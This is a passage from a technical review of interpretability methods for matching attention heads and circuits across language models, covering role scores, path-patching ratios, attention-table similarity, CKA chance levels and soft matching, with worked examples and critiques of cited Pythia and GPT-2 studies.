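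To get around this, one can learn a translation between the models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses an alignment step to transfer circuits between models of different sizes and families. The faithfulness of the transferred circuits often varied with circuit size in much the same way as that of circuits found directly in the target model, and in several cases the transferred circuits performed as well or better overall.

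This is useful for finding circuits, but it is harder to interpret as evidence that two models share one. An alignment with more freedom can more easily find a working circuit in the target model, whatever circuit it starts from. A suitable control would give the alignment a random circuit, or the source model's circuit for a different task, and check that the result is clearly worse. Another option is to compare how each model responds to altered copies of itself, which avoids translating between the models, but a claim about particular heads still requires a way to match them.

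## Matching attention heads by the role they play

Head labels don't correspond between models of different sizes, but researchers can still test every head in both models for the same predefined behaviour, such as copying names. They use role scores, which measure how strongly a head shows that behaviour.

### How to score a role

Some role scores use only a head's attention weights. For previous-token heads, Trott averages the attention that each token of a sentence gives to the token just before it:

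$$S_{\text{prev}}(h)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $A_h(i,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on token $j$ when the model processes token $i$.

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined them by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token last time, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. The usual score covers only the first half of this definition. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1,\dots,r'_{50}$, and calculate

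$$S_{\text{ind}}(h)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}A_h(r'_i,\,r_{i+1}),$$

where $r_{51}$ is the first token of the second copy. They average the result over 1,000 such sequences. Tigges and colleagues use much the same score. For duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, they measure the attention from $r'_i$ back to $r_i$.

The scores for successor heads and name movers ignore attention and test what a head would write if it attended to the right token. A successor head raises the score of "Friday" when the text contains "Thursday". To test for this, Tigges and colleagues calculate

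$$M=W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ converts the result to logits. The entry $M[x][y]$ shows how much the head would raise token $y$ after attending to token $x$. The test set consists of numbers, days and months. The score is the share of pairs, such as (3, 4), for which the true successor gets a higher value than every other item in the set.

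The copy score for name movers is computed similarly. The computation takes the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block, applies the head's value and output matrices, and converts the result to logits. The score is the share of samples in which that name is among the top five tokens.

Copy-suppression heads need a more elaborate test, which covers both attention and output. The experimenter removes everything from the head's output except its negative effect on words it attends to, and keeps even that only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is most inclined to predict at that point. The score is

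$$S_{\text{sup}}(h)=1-\frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}},$$

where $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the change in the model's predictions after this partial removal, and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the change after replacing the head's whole output with its average. Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over ordinary web text. A score of 1 means that copy suppression accounts for everything the head does.

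A threshold that works for one score may be too low for another. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far scores about 0.014 on the induction test, but its previous-token score on a 20-token sentence is 0.14. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore seven times the uninformative level for induction heads, but on short sentences a head that has learned nothing would pass it as a previous-token head.

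### Testing each step of the IOI algorithm

A high role score doesn't show that a head takes part in a particular circuit. For example, a head can have a perfect copy score and never attend to a name in an IOI prompt. Tigges and colleagues therefore included a head in their IOI analysis only if it scored above 10% on the test for its role and disabling it lowered the logit difference. They applied both conditions again at each checkpoint, so the heads counted as name movers could change between checkpoints.

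In practice, the 10% threshold applies only to the heads that act directly on the output. The test for S-inhibition heads was whether removing the head's positional information lowered the logit difference, reduced the name movers' attention to the right name and increased their attention to the wrong one. Induction and duplicate-token heads only had to score above average.

They measured each head's effect with path patching, which isolates one head's influence on a chosen set of receivers. The experimenter reruns the normal prompt with that head's activation from the altered prompt, keeps every other head's activation normal, and records the receivers' new values. The experimenter then inserts those values into another normal run and measures the change in the logit difference.

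For each step of the algorithm, the results go into a ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{h\in G}|e_h|}{\sum_{h\in H}|e_h|}.$$

Here $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ through the receivers, $H$ contains all the heads that could affect those receivers, and $G$ contains only those with the expected role. The three ratios cover the following steps:

1. Name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the logits.
2. S-inhibition heads act on the name movers.
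3. Induction and duplicate-token heads act on the S-inhibition heads.

Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios for Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed for Pythia-160m, and about a third of such checkpoints for the larger models. The first ratio was above 70%, and the ratios were generally above 50%. They stayed roughly level for the rest of training and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed function. Unlike the larger models' circuits, Pythia-160m's had no duplicate-token heads.

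This is the main evidence that the IOI algorithm persists when the heads that carry it out change. It is better evidence than role scores alone because the ratios measure whether the groups of heads influence each other in the expected order.

### A successor head and its replacement

The same change during training can affect role scores and overlap scores differently. In Pythia-160m, the main successor head, (5,9), loses its successor behaviour towards the end of training, while (11,0) becomes a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the task with years stays stable. A role comparison shows no change, because the model has a successor head before and after. If the circuit search drops (5,9) and adds (11,0), an overlap score counts one lost node and one new one, along with all their edges.

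The replacement can't be exact, however. Layer 11 is the last layer of Pythia-160m, and Pythia's heads don't feed the MLP block of their own layer, so (11,0) can affect only the logits. Head (5,9) could also influence the heads and MLP blocks of six later layers. If any of these components used its output, that part of the mechanism must have changed too. The three ratios can't be used to check this, because Tigges and colleagues calculated them only for IOI, which doesn't use successor heads.

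### How role matching can overstate stability

Role matching can only find roles that someone has already described. The ratios offer some protection because the denominator includes heads without a known role. Tigges and colleagues point out that the ratio would fall if these heads produced a larger share of the effect. But at a ratio of 70%, unclassified heads account for the other 30%, and entirely different heads could replace them at the next checkpoint without changing the ratio. The denominator of the first ratio also excludes the MLP blocks, so that ratio does not measure a shift of work from heads to MLPs.

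Research on few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, shows that a role no one has described yet can mislead researchers. Many researchers attributed this ability to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. To score a head for this role, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

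Across 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads barely overlapped, but function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it much more. In Pythia-70m, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Someone who scored heads only for induction would find induction heads in every model and could easily conclude that models of all sizes learn from examples in the same way.

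Adding up role scores can hide further changes. To follow each role over training, Tigges and colleagues summed its score over all heads in the circuit and normalised the sum across checkpoints for each model. One head with a score of 0.8 and eight heads with scores of 0.1 give the same sum. After normalisation, even two models whose sums differ tenfold can have identical curves. The curves are suitable for comparing when a role appears, but they can't show that two models have it to the same degree. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens at all the sizes they tested. A later passage in the paper describes the curves as showing only each model's top head, so it is unclear which calculation they used.

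The sum also usually rises when the circuit search returns more heads, even if the model hasn't changed. In the larger Pythia models, more heads play the same role, so the number of heads should appear next to the sum.

A ratio can also stay the same while both its parts change. Suppose that at one checkpoint the name movers and copy-suppression heads account for 2.1 of a total direct effect of 3.0, and at a later checkpoint they account for 0.7 of 1.0. The ratio is 70% both times, but the heads' combined effect has fallen by two thirds.

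Because the ratio uses absolute values, it also can't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small on IOI and help the Pythia models, but effects of the same size would contribute equally to the ratio in both. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately, with signed totals, avoids both problems.

A ratio is also hard to judge without knowing how many heads the group contains. If 3 of 96 upstream heads produce half of the effect, they clearly matter more than most, but a group of 40 would produce about 42% of the effect even if all heads contributed equally. Knowing the group's size matters most for the third step, where any head with an above-average score can join.

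### How thresholds can hide stability

A threshold can also make a circuit look less stable than it is. With a cutoff of 0.10, a head whose score slips from 0.11 to 0.09 counts as having lost its role, even though it has changed far less than a head that falls from 0.90 to 0.11 and counts as having kept it.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Their induction scores rise early in training, then decline as their function-vector scores grow. They never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. A fixed score cutoff would make this gradual change look like one head disappearing and another appearing, although it is the same head throughout.

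In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) used a cutoff to identify induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia-1b, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. A head qualified if it gave the token predicted by induction at least 50 times as much attention as it gave other tokens on average. The set of heads that qualified when the circuit formed had a Jaccard index of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set.

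Yet about two thirds of the final heads already qualified within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. If both results are for the same early sets, those sets must have been considerably larger than the final ones. For example, if an early set is 1.7 times as large as the final set and includes two thirds of its heads, the Jaccard index between them is 0.33. Much of the low overlap would then come from early heads that later stopped qualifying.

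Xu disabled groups of these heads to test whether they still mattered. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, and no longer contributed to induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which the cutoff excluded even though they were still important, because finding the earlier occurrence of a token is one step of induction. For heads that fall below the cutoff, a causal test is therefore more informative than the score.

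A head can get a different role label when the same model is measured again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sorted the heads of five Pythia models into roles such as previous-token head and attention sink. When the prompts were resampled and the model was left unchanged, only 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label. Halving or doubling the thresholds for assigning roles changed 7% to 35% of the labels. If a fifth of the labels differ between two checkpoints, much of that difference could therefore be noise.

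Conclusions about groups of heads can be more robust. In the same study, attention sinks were under-represented in the circuits of all five models at every threshold tested, even though many individual labels changed. Researchers comparing checkpoints could also repeat their analysis at several thresholds and report the scores along with the labels.

### Previous-token heads across seeds and sizes

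Trott studied previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size at 16 checkpoints. Trott ran the models on sentences from ten English stories, calculated $S_{\text{prev}}$ for every head, and tracked the highest score in each model over training.

The scores rose at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

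These correlations are high partly because all the curves have the same simple shape. Eleven of the checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, before most of the rise. If each curve were flat and then jumped to a higher level, two curves that jumped one checkpoint apart around step 1,000 would still have a correlation of about 0.86. Checkpoints near that step are roughly a factor of two apart, so the results show that timing agrees to within about a factor of two. This is still close agreement for a training run of 143,000 steps.

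In larger models, the highest head score rose earlier and more steeply and reached a higher peak. Some of this difference may come from tracking only the highest score. Pythia-410m has 384 heads and Pythia-14m has 24, and the maximum of 384 scores will tend to be higher than the maximum of 24 even if a typical head is no different. Comparing the average score of the top 5% of heads in each model would reduce this effect.

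Position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14m, the strongest previous-token heads emerged in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but there was little agreement otherwise. Requiring matched heads to be in the same layer would therefore reject many pairs that match in function and timing. The study relies on attention alone, and Trott notes that it doesn't test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

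### When the right attention pattern has no effect

A head's attention pattern can be a poor indicator of its contribution to a task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads by their attention on four tasks in the same three models, then disabled those heads. The models differ in design and training data. Pythia-1b and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, whereas OLMoE sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLP blocks in each layer.

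For IOI, Xu picked the five heads with the strongest name-mover pattern in each model. Each head's score was its attention from the last token to the right name, divided by its attention to the wrong name (using whichever of the wrong name's two mentions received more attention). Five S-inhibition heads had the opposite pattern, attending more to the wrong name. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after disabling each group. The numbers in brackets are averages for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

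| | Pythia-1b | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's accuracy | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads disabled | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover pattern disabled | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition pattern disabled | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

All three models have heads with the name-mover pattern, but OLMoE is the only one in which disabling them does much more damage than disabling random heads. In Pythia-1b, disabling them slightly raises accuracy. The previous-token heads are essential only in Pythia-1b. Disabling them left its accuracy on the task with years unchanged, so it does not break the model altogether.

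Accuracy doesn't capture every effect, however. In OLMoE, disabling the S-inhibition heads left accuracy about the same but reduced the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still usually gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, but by a much smaller margin.

Xu classifies Pythia-1b's name-mover heads as correlates, meaning that they show the right pattern without causing the behaviour. They may be better described as redundant, because they evidently contribute something once the S-inhibition heads are disabled. When Xu disabled both groups together, accuracy fell to 37.6%, about 20 points lower than when only the S-inhibition heads were disabled, and the average logit difference changed from 4.00 to −0.47.

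This also helps reconcile the result with the high ratios that Tigges and colleagues found. They selected name movers by what the heads write, and measured each head's direct effect while holding the other heads fixed. Xu selected them by where they attend, and let the rest of the model adjust after disabling them. A group of name movers can account for most of the heads' direct effect on the logits even if the model answers correctly without them. Name movers could therefore have the same role in both models as measured by direct effect, even if the models depend on them to different degrees.

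The most striking mismatch came from a task in which the prompt names two people and their cities, and the model has to recall where one of them lives. Disabling the five Pythia-1b heads that best matched the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and their attention to the right city was a side effect. After Xu excluded such heads, disabling the next five lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if those heads perform the task. The same exclusion failed in OLMo 1B, where some attention sinks contributed to the task, so it seems necessary to disable heads one at a time to find out what they do.

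The study covers only the final checkpoint of one training run per model, so the differences could come from the seed as much as from the design or data. Xu also reports, as a side result, that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas the team that discovered the IOI circuit found 99.3%. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the exact figures for the other models deserve some caution too.

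A head's attention pattern can also change during training without a matching change in its contribution. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) followed a fixed set of heads over 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4b. Their attention increasingly resembled its final profile, but their role in the tested computations did not grow. A rising role score would have suggested that a circuit was forming.

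### Equal scores, different scope

Two heads can also have similar scores and both affect the task, yet respond to different things. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) examined how Pythia models use context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They scored each head by its attention from the noun to the word that settles the noun's meaning, and looked for heads whose scores rose as the model got better at telling meanings apart.

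In Pythia-14m, two heads in layer 3 stood out, (3,1) and (3,2). Head (3,2) gave an average of 76% of its attention to the word that settles the noun's meaning. But in these sentences that word always comes just before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would also score well. Rivière and Trott therefore put a filler phrase between the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and wrote new sentences in which a verb or another noun settles the meaning.

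With the filler phrase, (3,1) still attended to "friendly", but (3,2) switched to "of". Neither head passed the second test. In Pythia-410m, several heads passed both tests, including (1,7) and (1,14). The original score would have grouped (3,2) with (1,14), although only (1,14) keeps attending to the informative word when that word moves. Pythia-410m therefore contains heads with a broader scope, but the result doesn't show that its heads are broader in general, because the larger model also has 16 times as many heads and so more chances for at least one to pass every test.

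To test whether the heads mattered, Rivière and Trott disabled their attention and measured how well the model's representations predicted human ratings of how closely two uses of a word are related. Predictive power fell about 30 times as much in Pythia-14m as in Pythia-410m. In the larger model's best layer, disabling these heads did no more damage than disabling control heads. The larger model's more general heads were therefore less necessary, probably because other heads could do the same thing. The comparison is uneven because they selected two of 24 heads in the small model and six of 384 in the large one. They also tested only the original sentences, so the results can't show whether the more general heads matter more when the informative word is further away.

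In Pythia-14m, the heads' importance also changed during training. Disabling (3,1) did more damage early on, and disabling (3,2) did more damage later. Because (3,2) depends on the informative word being next to the noun, the model may have kept the disambiguation role but performed it on a narrower range of sentences. Role scores based on the original sentences would show only that one disambiguation head had replaced another. Detecting the narrowing would require scoring both heads on the altered sentences at every checkpoint.

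## Matching attention heads by similarity

One can also run two models on the same text and check whether a head in one attends to the same tokens as a head in the other, which doesn't require defining a role first. A head's attention weights form a table with a row for each token and a column for each token it could attend to. Because the rows and columns correspond to tokens rather than directions in the residual stream, the tables can be compared even when the models differ in seed or width, as long as both split text into the same tokens.

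### Head stability across retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used these tables to measure how reliably a head reappears when one trains the same kind of model again. They pick one model as the anchor and score each of its heads in four steps:

1. Run the anchor and a retrained model on a prompt, and calculate the cosine similarity between the head's table and that of every head in the same layer of the retrained model.
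2. Average each similarity over all prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match.
4. Repeat this for every other retrained model and average the results.

In one formula, the stability of head $i$ in anchor $m$ is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),A_j^{n}(p)\big),$$

where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's table for prompt $p$ written out as one long vector, $P$ is the set of prompts, $N$ is the number of trained models, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$. Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

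Bali and colleagues applied this to 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Of these configurations, 24 combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with either the Adam or AdamW optimiser. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They trained each of these configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens. They trained the other two, which have the shape of GPT-2 small, five times each on 9 billion tokens.

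Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in those deeper models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

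They tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. That correlation is weaker evidence than the optimiser comparison. For two-layer models it is always 1 or −1 because it is calculated from only two points, and for eight-layer models it ranges from −0.03 to −0.84.

Stability also fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop would occur even if every head behaved the same way at both lengths. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row, and the next few rows leave little room for heads to differ. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{H_n/n}$ over $n$ tokens, where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$.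 This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Longer prompts therefore separate heads better, and scores from prompts of different lengths aren't comparable.

The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads that write to it, but Bali and colleagues measured it differently, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes the similarities between all pairs of inputs within each model, then compares the two models' sets of similarities. It ignores rotations of the residual stream, so it is suitable for comparing models trained from different seeds. However, a CKA of 0.9 and a head stability of 0.7 are not on the same scale.

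CKA can also be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that its chance level rises with the width of the activations relative to the number of samples. The smaller models in the stability study have a residual stream of width 512. If each of the 100 prompts contributed one activation vector, the expected linear CKA between two sets of independent random activations would be about 0.84. With 4,000 vectors, one for each token, it would be about 0.11. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. Bali and colleagues also used a non-linear form of CKA, which has its own chance level. One could measure that level by shuffling the prompts in one of the two models and recalculating CKA.

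### Best match or one-to-one assignment

Best matching and Hungarian matching, the standard algorithm for one-to-one assignment, can give very different scores for the same models. Bali and colleagues write that best matching "obviates the need for Hungarian matching", and they are right in the sense that neither method depends on the order of the heads. The table shows invented similarities between three heads of model A and three of model B.

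| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

B1 is the best match for all three heads of model A, with an average similarity of 0.85. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, and its average is only 0.60. When each head of model B is matched to its most similar head in A, B1 and B2 both match A1, B3 matches A3, and the average is 0.62.

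The 0.85 means that every head in A has a close match in B, but it would be just as high if B2 and B3 did something A never does. The 0.62 shows that some heads in B have no close match in A. The 0.60 measures whether the two models have the same kinds of head in the same numbers. When both models have the same number of heads, the one-to-one score cannot exceed the best-match score in either direction.

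Best match is enough to support a claim that both models contain a name mover. Showing that both circuits are built from the same set of heads requires the one-to-one score, or at least best matches in both directions. One-to-one assignment can also exaggerate differences. If one head in B does what three similar heads do in A, two of A's heads end up in poor pairs, even though B may have lost no function.

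Individual pairs can also mislead when read on their own. The assignment above separates A1 from B1, the most similar pair in the table, because pairing them would lower the total similarity. A reader might conclude from this that A1 had turned into B2.

The dip in stability in the middle layers may partly reflect redundancy among heads in the early and late layers. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that heads in early and late layers resembled their neighbours, while those in the middle layers were more distinct. If all the heads in a layer look alike, each will have a good match in a retrained model, even if its own counterpart is missing. Reporting each head's average similarity to all candidates alongside its similarity to its best match would help to show how much of the high stability in early and late layers comes from redundancy.

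### Why unrelated heads can look alike

One reason is that many heads are attention sinks. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists attention to the first token among the common patterns. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) found similar column-shaped attention maps in nearly all heads of the last layers, where a column means that most tokens attend to the same one.

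Suppose two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token, and one spends the remaining 10% on the right name while the other spends it on a comma. The cosine similarity of their attention rows is 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. With 70% on the first token, it is still 0.84. Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest lowers the similarity in this example to 0. But rescaling also magnifies noise in heads that have almost no attention left over, so it is safer to report the similarity both with and without the first column.

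The number of similar heads also differs between models. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up the processing of long texts by using a few representative heads in place of the rest. One representative was enough for all 32 heads in a Llama model, whereas a Qwen model needed about four. The paper tested performance rather than cosine similarity, but the result suggests that a high best-match score would be less informative in the Llama model.

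Two heads with identical attention tables can still write different outputs. Matching on attention alone could therefore pair a name mover head, which raises a name's logit, with a copy-suppression head that lowers it.

As with Trott's highest role scores, best-match scores also tend to rise with the number of heads to choose from. Gröger and colleagues prove that if chance similarities have mean $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$, the expected maximum of $M$ of them satisfies

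$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\le \mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. As an example, suppose that similarities between unrelated heads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 candidates then averages 0.64, the best of 144 averages 0.76, and the best of 1,024 averages 0.82. A larger model thus looks more similar to everything, even if none of its heads corresponds to anything in the smaller one. Real heads are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

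When Bali and colleagues let heads match across all layers instead of just their own, scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. Pool size may also help explain why the gap between the most and least stable layers was a little smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8.

To correct for the pool, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, then repeat the whole search for the maximum. They do this many times and take a high percentile of the maxima, say the 95th, as a threshold $\tau$. Scores below $\tau$ become 0, and a score $s$ above it becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. If $\tau$ is 0.80, a best match of 0.85 shrinks to 0.25. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and applies each shuffle to all layers of a model at once, so that the inputs stay matched across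 its layers.

Both papers compare activations, so the method needs changes for attention heads. Attention tables from different prompts have the same size only if the prompts have equal length. More importantly, a previous-token head has nearly the same table for every prompt. Shuffling the prompts hardly lowers its similarity to its true counterpart, so the correction could dismiss a perfect match as chance. For heads whose attention depends on position, a better baseline would be the best match among heads known to have other roles.

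A simpler safeguard is to choose the matches on one set of prompts and calculate the score on another, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does for individual units. This removes matches that looked good only on the first set. It doesn't help with heads that resemble each other on all text, such as those that attend to the first token.

### Models with different numbers of layers and heads

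Matching heads only within the same layer limits the number of candidates, but it makes no sense for models of different depths. The usual substitute is to match layers by relative depth, which pairs layer 6 of 12 with layer 16 of 32.

There is some evidence that similar heads occur at similar relative depths. Between retrained models of equal depth, most heads found their best match in the same layer, although matches for middle-layer heads often came from neighbouring layers. In models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way up. Bali and colleagues also mapped heads from all their configurations in two dimensions, based on each head's outputs, and heads of similar relative depth clustered together. But these models have at most 12 layers, and clustering on a map does not show that individual heads match. Trott also found that previous-token heads often emerged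 in different layers in different seeds.

One compromise is to allow matches within a window of relative depth and report how the score changes as the window widens. The number of candidate heads still differs between models. A window covering a fifth of the depth holds about 29 heads in Pythia-160m and 205 in Pythia-2.8b.

One-to-one assignment between the 144 heads of Pythia-160m and the 1,024 heads of Pythia-2.8b leaves 880 heads unmatched and normally ignores them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, use three small networks to show how ignoring unmatched units can mislead. Networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z's six units are copies of the units in X and Y. Both best match and one-to-one assignment give Z a perfect score with each of X and Y, which could wrongly suggest that X and Y are alike.

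Their alternative, soft matching, gives every unit an equal share of its own network and pairs the shares instead of the units. Each head of the 144 would hold a share of 1/144 and each head of the 1,024 a share of 1/1,024, so each head of the smaller model has to divide its share among at least eight heads of the larger one. The score is

$$s=\max_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the similarity of heads $i$ and $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the share that they exchange. In the example of X, Y and Z, soft matching gives Z a score of only 0.5 with each of the others.

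*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes this by leaving a chosen fraction of the shares unmatched. One simulation compared a network of 100 units with two others. The first contained all 100 units plus 60 units of noise, and the second contained 80 of the 100 plus 20 different ones. Ordinary soft matching scored the second network higher, at 0.415 against 0.339, because it had to match the noise units. Partial matching scored the first higher, at 0.715 against 0.645.

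These methods were designed for single neurons and brain recordings, but they work with any matrix of similarities. The table below shows their results for two invented cases. In the first, the larger model has one exact copy of each of the smaller model's 144 heads, plus 880 unrelated heads. In the second, it has seven copies of each, plus 16 unrelated heads. Unrelated heads have a similarity of 0.

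| Method | One copy of each | Seven copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, starting from the 144 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best match, starting from the 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| One-to-one assignment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft matching | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Partial soft matching of 14% of the shares | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Soft matching is the right choice if the claim is that the larger model does the same things with more heads. If the claim is only that it still contains the smaller model's heads, one-to-one assignment or partial matching is better, and the number of unmatched heads should appear next to the score. Partial matching also requires choosing what fraction to leave out, and leaving out more raises the score. Kapoor and colleagues choose the point where matching further units starts to increase the mismatch steeply. This works well when the surplus is noise, but surplus heads may be backups or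 may each do part of the work of one of the smaller model's heads, in which case there may be no such point.

### Similarity of the signals heads receive

Two heads can attend to the same token for different reasons. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, compare the information that causes a head to attend where it does. A head's attention from token $d$ to token $s$ depends on the score

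$$x_d^\top\,\Omega\,x_s,\qquad \Omega=W_QW_K^\top=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens. The sum is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits the head's matching rule into pairs of directions, one for the token that attends and one for the token it attends to. The residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so one can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. The method removes the most important contributions until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed contributions are the head's signals.

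One study compares two heads by summing the signals each receives, scaling the sums to length 1 and taking their cosine. It does this separately for the attending token and the attended token. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in GPT-2 small, the study compared a typical circuit for prompts that mention the correct name first with one for prompts that mention it second.

Head (5,9) received almost the same signals whether the right name came first or second, but the signals to the name mover (9,9) differed. Between the two cases, its signals had a negative cosine at the attending token and a cosine near zero at the attended token, even though the head attends to the right name in both. Reversing both signals would leave the attention score unchanged, but it can't explain this difference because both cosines would then be close to −1. The signals appear to mark the right name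 as the second item in a pair when it comes second, while the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. These descriptions are only suggestive because they come from a language model that read the texts where each signal was strongest.

Conversely, head (3,2) in one circuit and head (4,7) in the other received closely matching signals. An overlap score would count them as different nodes and count (9,9) as shared.

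All of these comparisons are within one model. Like activation patching, they don't work directly between seeds or between models of different widths. Checkpoints of one run are an intermediate case, since their coordinates start out the same but can drift.

Signals may still be comparable across models through the text that activates them. To describe a signal, Franco and colleagues score pairs of tokens in ordinary text by how strongly they activate it. The scores are for token pairs, so one could calculate them for two models on the same text and correlate them. Two signals would then count as the same if the same token pairs activate them.

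### Similarity of weight subspaces

Attention tables and signals both depend on the prompts. One can avoid this by comparing the heads' weights. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head's query matrix reads from only 64 of them. These 64 dimensions form a subspace, and the same is true of the key, value and output matrices. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much two such subspaces overlap:

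$$\mathrm{PK}=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. The projection kernel is 10 if the subspaces share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, and 64 if they are identical.

Two random subspaces have an expected projection kernel of $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, rather than 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 according to the formula in the paper. Scores between real weight matrices vary more than this, even for the kinds of pair that come closest to random, so a score of 6 (about six standard deviations above the mean) is less significant than the formula suggests. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the formula as a significance test.

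An advantage of the projection kernel is that it stays the same when the coordinates within a head change. It also ignores the size of the weights, so a head that has nearly stopped using a direction gets the same score as one that relies on it.

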